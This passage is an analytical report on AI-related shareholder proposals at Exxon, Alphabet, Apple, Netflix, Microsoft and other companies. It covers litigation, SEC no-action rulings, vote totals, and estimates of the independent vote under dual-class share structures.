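The filers withdrew the proposal on 2 February and promised not to refile it, but Exxon continued its lawsuit. On 22 May Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the case against Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over the Dutch group. He let the case against Arjuna continue, reasoning that withdrawing one proposal did not stop Arjuna from submitting another like it. Five days later Arjuna promised "unconditionally and irrevocably" never again to submit a proposal on greenhouse gases or climate change to Exxon's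 shareholders. It later confirmed that the promise covered proposals it might submit as someone else's representative.

Exxon still objected that Arjuna could work "behind the scenes" with other activists, a worry that applies to any campaign in which one group drafts a proposal and another files it. In his order of 17 June, *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Arjuna Capital, LLC* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), Pittman accepted the assurances of Arjuna's lawyer on this point and added that Exxon could not sue Arjuna over what its allies might do independently. He dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute. He mocked Arjuna for dropping its proposal "at the first hint of litigation", but thought nobody could blame a boutique firm for backing out of a fight with Exxon.

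The court therefore never ruled on whether Exxon could have excluded the proposal. Arjuna could still file at other companies, and at Exxon on other subjects, but it permanently gave up filing at Exxon on the proposal's subject. That was a large concession by the standards of the SEC process, in which a filer who lost usually lost one proposal for one season.

### The 2026 proposal at Alphabet

Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) announced in February that Vancity had filed its proposal at Alphabet with Open MIC's support. The 2024 filers had asked the board to report annually on the risks of generative AI and on whether its remedies worked. Vancity instead asked the board to commission one third-party assessment of additional steps Alphabet could take against false information, and to give shareholders a summary. Vancity did not ask for annual updates or a measure of success. Its request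 is broader in one respect, because the operative paragraph refers to "false information on the platform" and AI appears only in the title and the supporting argument.

The two organisations called for an outside assessor in a letter to shareholders, *Preventing Material Risks from AI-generated Misinformation* (Vancity Investment Management and Open MIC, 2026), which ICCR hosted on its website. They argued that Alphabet was assessing its own work, and that developers can get used to their own systems' errors and come to treat them as acceptable. Alphabet had abandoned its one attempt at an external AI ethics council in 2019, after a backlash from employees and the public.

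Alphabet's board replied that the company already managed the problem through its AI Principles and tools including the FACTS Leaderboard, which tests the factual accuracy of AI models. Vancity and Open MIC pointed out that Google's own researchers run the leaderboard, and that the board had cited it without giving Gemini's score. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in April 2026, with an average of only 69%. The board also mentioned SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated content with a hidden watermark. The investors countered that publicly available tools defeat leading watermarks, including SynthID, between 57% and 100% of the time.

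Parts of the letter are careless with numbers. A score of 69% on a benchmark does not mean that 31% of Gemini's everyday answers are wrong, because the error rate depends on what people ask. To "confirm" the finding, the investors asked Gemini how often it produced false information and printed its reply of 31.2%. A chatbot's account of its own accuracy is poor evidence, and the letter itself argues that chatbots are unreliable. The letter also cites an analysis that found about nine in ten of the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results accurate, while Open MIC's February announcement put false claims at nearly 17%.

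The legal risk is easier to establish. Google was facing defamation and product liability suits in several places. In early June, in a ruling that was not yet final, a Munich court temporarily barred it from spreading false claims about two publishers through its AI summaries. According to Open MIC's *Google’s AI Misinformation Risk*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, not as search results pointing to other people's statements.

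### Working out the independent vote

Alphabet's shareholders voted on Vancity's proposal on 5 June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis that takes its totals from the company's SEC filing, reports 1,146 million votes for the proposal and 11,180 million against. Alphabet includes the roughly 44 million abstentions in the total, so the proposal received 9.26% of the vote (1,146 million out of 12,370 million).

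Insiders own nearly all of Alphabet's 835.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, or 8,358 million votes in total. If all of these votes went against the proposal, outside shareholders cast the other 2,822 million votes against it. The 1,146 million votes in favour were then 28.9% of the outside votes for or against, as Open MIC reports. The analysis gives 28.6% because it counts abstentions.

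The two measures are linked by a simple formula:

overall vote = independent vote × outside shareholders' share of all votes cast

Dividing 9.26% by 28.9% gives about 32% as outside shareholders' share of the votes cast. This is lower than their 41% share of the voting power at this meeting because many of them did not vote and the calculation assumes that every insider did. The same division can also check the 2024 results.

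| Meeting | Overall vote | Independent vote | Implied share of votes cast by outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2024 | 16.7% | 53.6% | 31% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | 17.61% | 45.7% | 39% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | 9.26% | 28.9% | 32% |

The two Alphabet rows are hard to reconcile. Outside shareholders may have voted in much greater numbers in 2024, or Open MIC may have subtracted fewer insider votes that year. If the insiders' share had been 32% in 2024 too, the independent vote would have been about 55%, a majority. The overall votes are safer to compare, and on that measure support fell by nearly half.

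Support for another AI proposal at Alphabet, on the data used to train AI, was 12.31% in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, so investors had not turned against all AI proposals there. The change in Vancity's wording may have lost it votes, since some investors who want figures on AI errors may not want a company to "eliminate false information" in general.

The lower vote also makes it harder to bring the proposal back. If the 2024 and 2026 proposals count as the same subject, Alphabet could exclude a third, because 9.26% is below the 15% needed after a second vote. If Vancity's request counts as a new subject, the threshold is 5%, which it easily passed.

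## AI proposals from the AFL-CIO and other filers

In 2024 the AI proposals with the highest overall votes came from the labour movement, not from Open MIC's partners. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, has investment funds that manage more than $12 billion. One group of these funds, the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, filed AI proposals at six companies for that year's meetings. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee (2026) count about 55 AI proposals in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025.

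### What the unions' funds wanted to know

The funds asked Apple for a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its business, including any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Their requests to Disney, Comcast, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery also covered the board's role in overseeing AI. None of the requests required a company to adopt guidelines, so a company without any could comply by saying so.

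In their supporting statements, the funds warned that employers might use AI to make biased personnel decisions or to automate jobs, which could lead to mass layoffs. Hollywood's writers and performers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the funds argued that ethical guidelines could prevent similar costly disputes. They also opposed training AI on copyrighted works or performers' voices without consent and payment, and using it to replace professional writers.

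The AFL-CIO's press release was much blunter than the request in its proposals. Treasury & Risk's *Existential risks AI anxiety fueling stream of shareholder proposals* (2024) quotes the release's warning about "the AI dehumanization of the American workforce". The proposals' mild wording probably helped them, since an investor with no interest in union politics could still want to know how Netflix uses AI.

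### Siri, smart meters and ordinary business

In October 2023 Apple asked SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal. In correspondence that the SEC (2024) released, Apple argued that AI was part of virtually every product it made, from Siri to car crash detection, so a report on its use might have to cover the supply chain, financial planning and even the energy use of Apple's buildings. Apple cited earlier rulings on smart electricity meters and fuel cells, in which the staff had treated the choice of technology as management's business. It also argued that bias and layoffs were old problems that could occur without AI, and that the funds were trying to micromanage the company.

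Segal Marco Advisors, the consultancy that filed the proposal for the funds, replied that AI had become a significant social policy issue, which would exempt the proposal from the ordinary-business exclusion. It cited hearings in Congress, Collins Dictionary's choice of "AI" as its word of the year, and a database of nearly 1,200 AI incidents and controversies since 2009, 192 of them in 2023.

Disney made similar arguments. The legal writer Tonkovic reports that it also said using AI in creative work was a fundamental part of its business and raised complex intellectual property questions that shareholders could not properly assess.

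The staff refused both requests on 3 January 2024. They concluded that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters", as they had about a proposal on Meta's metaverse in 2022, and that it did not micromanage the company. They didn't explain which arguments had persuaded them. Under the guidance then in force, they were to consider whether an issue had a "broad societal impact". Apple had conceded that some new uses of AI might meet this test, but argued that such a general request for information did not.

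### Two withdrawals and three votes

The funds withdrew their proposals at Disney and Comcast after both companies promised to disclose more about their use of AI, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cave, O'Brien and Hearon, 2024). SHARE also reported the withdrawals. Neither source gives the detailed terms, so it is hard to judge whether the companies agreed to the whole request.

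SHARE gave more detail about its own agreement with the US health insurer UnitedHealth, which promised a report within the next quarter on its ethical guidelines, governance, limits and complaint procedures for AI. In May 2024, UnitedHealth published a section on responsible AI in its sustainability report.

Cave and colleagues suggest that Disney, Comcast and UnitedHealth made commitments because they expected high votes for the proposals. This is plausible for Disney, where directors and executives held less than 1% of the voting power. At Comcast, directors and executives held 34%, so the proposal was much less likely to win a majority.

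The other three companies put the proposal to a vote. It received 37.53% support at Apple in February 2024 (PRI, *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*), 24.02% at Warner Bros. Discovery in May and 43.29% at Netflix in June. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General, two of Apple's ten largest shareholders, announced their support before the Apple vote. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar said in ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* that BlackRock, Vanguard and Berkshire Hathaway, which together held about a fifth of Apple's stock, had probably not supported the proposal. If they didn't, nearly half of the remaining shareholders may have supported it. SHARE says the vote led Apple's chief executive to announce better disclosure later that year.

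### From transparency to human rights

The funds' sixth proposal in 2024 asked Amazon to create a board committee on the human rights risks of AI, and received 9.7% of the vote. In 2025 they asked Amazon and Lyft for independent assessments of how their use of AI affected human rights. Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO explained the reasoning in Proxy Preview's *A Human Rights Due Diligence Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that algorithms are increasingly used to set workers' quotas and direct their work, and that unions are the best way for workers to negotiate over this.

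The Lyft proposal was more closely tied to pay. Lyft uses AI to set fares and drivers' earnings, and the funds cited legal research on "algorithmic wage discrimination", in which a company pays each worker as little as its software predicts that worker will accept. They also cited a Chicago study that linked higher fares to neighbourhoods with more poverty or larger non-white populations. The proposal received 12.99% support, according to PRI's *Human rights impact on AI deployment at Lyft Inc*. Support among outside investors was higher, because Lyft's founders still held shares with extra votes.

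Average support for environmental and social proposals, excluding those from conservative filers, fell from 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025, according to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025). ISS supported 12% of environmental and social proposals, after supporting more than half the year before. Mishra (2025), in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, points out that support for AI proposals held up better than support for most others.

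By 2026 AI was less prominent in the federation's shareholder work. In May the AFL-CIO (2026) listed 17 proposals as its preliminary "key votes", the ones it most wants investors to support, and none had AI in its title. The closest were requests about data privacy at Home Depot and Lowe's and about human rights at Palantir, a data analysis company. The list doesn't cover everything the funds filed, and the federation had meanwhile taken its AI agenda directly to employers and legislators. The list also includes a proposal that Meta publish its vote results by class of share, which would remove much of the guesswork from estimates of the independent vote.

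### Guidelines or results

The AFL-CIO and Open MIC both mentioned deepfakes and false information, but their proposals otherwise had little in common.

| | AFL-CIO funds, 2024 reports | Open MIC and Arjuna, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Layoffs, bias, privacy violations, unpaid use of creative work, deepfakes | False information that generative AI produces or spreads |
| People affected | Employees, writers, performers, customers, the public | Users, voters, the public |
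| Report | How the company uses AI and any guidelines; the board's role, except at Apple | Annual assessment of risks, remedies and whether the remedies work |
| Companies | Four media companies and Apple | Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet |

The AFL-CIO's request covered far more subjects than those from Open MIC and Arjuna but demanded less about each. A company could satisfy the AFL-CIO by describing what it did and publishing its rules, while Open MIC and Arjuna wanted evidence that the rules worked.

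Their treatment of Microsoft shows how far apart these standards were. On 20 November 2023, Segal Marco cited Microsoft's published Responsible AI Standard as an example of the disclosure Apple lacked. Seventeen days later, Arjuna and its partners asked Microsoft's shareholders to vote that the company's disclosures were inadequate. Both positions are reasonable, but the two groups would probably have noticed the conflict if they had been coordinating their arguments.

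### An alliance in common, but no joint work on record

The AFL-CIO belongs to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, an ICCR initiative through which investors work together on companies' human rights records. ESG Investor reported in 2024 that other members had recently filed 14 proposals at technology companies, on risks including misinformation from generative AI. ICCR (2025) also lists the AFL-CIO's Disney proposal in its database. Open MIC often finds co-filers through ICCR, so it and the AFL-CIO had contacts in common and opportunities to share information.

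There is no record of the AFL-CIO and Open MIC filing together, sharing a draft or publicly endorsing each other's AI proposals. Segal Marco's filing letter to Apple names no co-filer or supporting organisation, whereas Azzad copied Open MIC on its 2021 letter. The AFL-CIO's key votes for 2025 include none of the Open MIC proposals described here. In its May 2026 list, the AFL-CIO recommends a proposal at Alphabet on immigration policy, but not Vancity's on misinformation. The two organisations may still have talked informally, which would leave no such record.

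New York City's pension funds asked Paramount for a report in almost the same words as the Netflix proposal, which suggests a shared draft or copying. Some of Open MIC's partners also vote with the unions. The AFL-CIO's survey of 2025 voting (2026) found that Zevin had supported all 11 of the key proposals it voted on, and Trillium all four. These votes show sympathy with the federation's aims but aren't evidence that it coordinates with Open MIC.

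### Board oversight and training data

In 2023, Trillium asked Alphabet to disclose more about its algorithms, and the proposal received 17.0% of the vote. In 2024, it asked Alphabet to amend its audit committee's charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing AI, and support fell to 7.4%. Jonas Kron of Trillium told Law.com that the company's AI principles were "great on paper" but needed to become part of its governance.

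SHARE filed at Alphabet too. In 2025 its request for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising won 14.3% of the overall vote and 37.7% of the independent vote. In 2026 SHARE turned to board oversight of AI.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit, focused on the data that companies use to train AI. Proposals from conservative filers usually receive very few votes, but its proposal at Microsoft in December 2024 received 36.19%, nearly twice as much as the misinformation proposal on the same ballot. The subject may explain the higher support, since investors of any politics can worry about copyright and privacy lawsuits.

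### Why some proposals did better

Cave and colleagues list the voting power of directors and executives at each company, which allows a rough correction for share structure. Dividing the overall vote by outsiders' share of voting power gives a minimum for the independent vote, again assuming all insiders vote against. At Meta this minimum is about 43% (16.7% divided by 0.389). It is lower than Open MIC's 53.6% because the calculation counts every outsider as having voted.

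| Company | Request | Glass Lewis advice | Insiders' voting power | Overall vote | Minimum independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | AI use, guidelines, board role | For | 1.8% | 43.3% | 44% |
| Apple | AI use, guidelines | For | Under 1% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | AI use, guidelines, board role | For | 1.8% | 24.0% | 24% |
| Paramount | AI use, guidelines, board role | For | 77.4% (one shareholder) | 2.4% | 11% |
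| Meta | Misinformation | For | 61.1% | 16.7% | 43% |
| Alphabet | Misinformation | For | 53.3% | 17.6% | 38% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Misinformation | Against | Under 1% | 21.2% | 21% |
| Alphabet | Audit committee charter | For | 53.3% | 7.4% | 16% |
| Amazon | New board committee | Against | 10.8% | 9.7% | 11% |

Share structure is the best-supported explanation for the difference in votes. The AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple received more than twice the share of the overall vote that Arjuna's proposals received at Meta or Alphabet. Most of that difference disappears when insiders' votes are excluded, and the misinformation proposal at Meta may well have had more support from outside shareholders than the AFL-CIO's had at Apple. But share structure can't explain the low vote at Microsoft, where insiders hold almost no shares.

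Existing disclosure and proxy advice probably explain much of the Microsoft result. Glass Lewis and ISS, the two main proxy advisers, opposed the Microsoft proposal because they thought the company already disclosed enough. Glass Lewis supported the same request at Meta and Alphabet, and ISS supported it at Meta. Because the advisers based their advice on disclosure, these votes can't show whether the disclosure or the advice mattered more. Some investors did assess disclosure themselves. The asset manager Candriam said in a statement published by PRI that it supported the Apple proposal because Apple's policies did not specifically address the harms AI could cause.

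Glass Lewis's advice alone explains little of the variation in votes. Between January 2023 and June 2024 it opposed only three of the 20 AI proposals that reached a ballot, and support for the other 17 ranged from 2.4% to 43.3%. Cave and colleagues knew ISS's recommendation in only seven cases, too few for a proper test.

Broad wording does not appear to have reduced support. Netflix's board complained that the request was vague and defined neither AI nor the operations the report should cover, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024), yet this proposal won the most support of any in the table. The proposals about boards did badly at every company. Cave and colleagues think investors found them too prescriptive, and the Alphabet ballot partly supports this explanation. The charter amendment won less than half as many votes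 as the misinformation report, with the same shareholders and the same advice from Glass Lewis. But in 2023 Harrington Investments had asked Alphabet only for an independent assessment of the audit committee's oversight, which required no change, and that proposal received 8.4%. Investors may be reluctant to second-guess how a board divides its work.

None of these explanations accounts for the 19-percentage-point gap in support between Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. The funds submitted the same proposal and supporting statement to both companies, Glass Lewis supported both proposals, and insiders held 1.8% of the voting power at each company. The companies' existing disclosures, their largest shareholders or ISS's advice could explain the gap, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

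### Several AI proposals on one ballot

Shareholders can vote for every proposal on a ballot, so similar proposals don't necessarily split the vote. They could still divide support if investors back only one AI proposal, but there is little sign of this at Alphabet. SHARE's advertising proposal there received 18.0% in 2023 and 18.6% in 2024, when Arjuna's misinformation proposal was added to the ballot. At Meta, support for a similar advertising proposal from Mercy Investment Services fell from 17.0% to 14.5% when Arjuna's was added, but the drop is small enough to have other causes.

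Amazon's results look more worrying for filers. Support for two long-running proposals about surveillance technology fell from 34.2% and 37.5% in 2023 to 16.8% and 19.1% in 2024, the year the AFL-CIO added its request for a board committee. Each lost more than 17 points, and the AFL-CIO's proposal received only 9.7%, so votes shifting to it cannot explain the whole decline.

The Microsoft ballot of December 2024 is better evidence that AI proposals can appeal to different investors. Shareholders who supported the training-data proposal but not the misinformation proposal cast at least 17.5% of the vote, nearly half the training-data proposal's total. At Alphabet in 2026, the training-data proposal also did better than Vancity's. Its 12.21% of the overall vote implies roughly 38% of the independent vote, compared with 28.9% for Vancity's.
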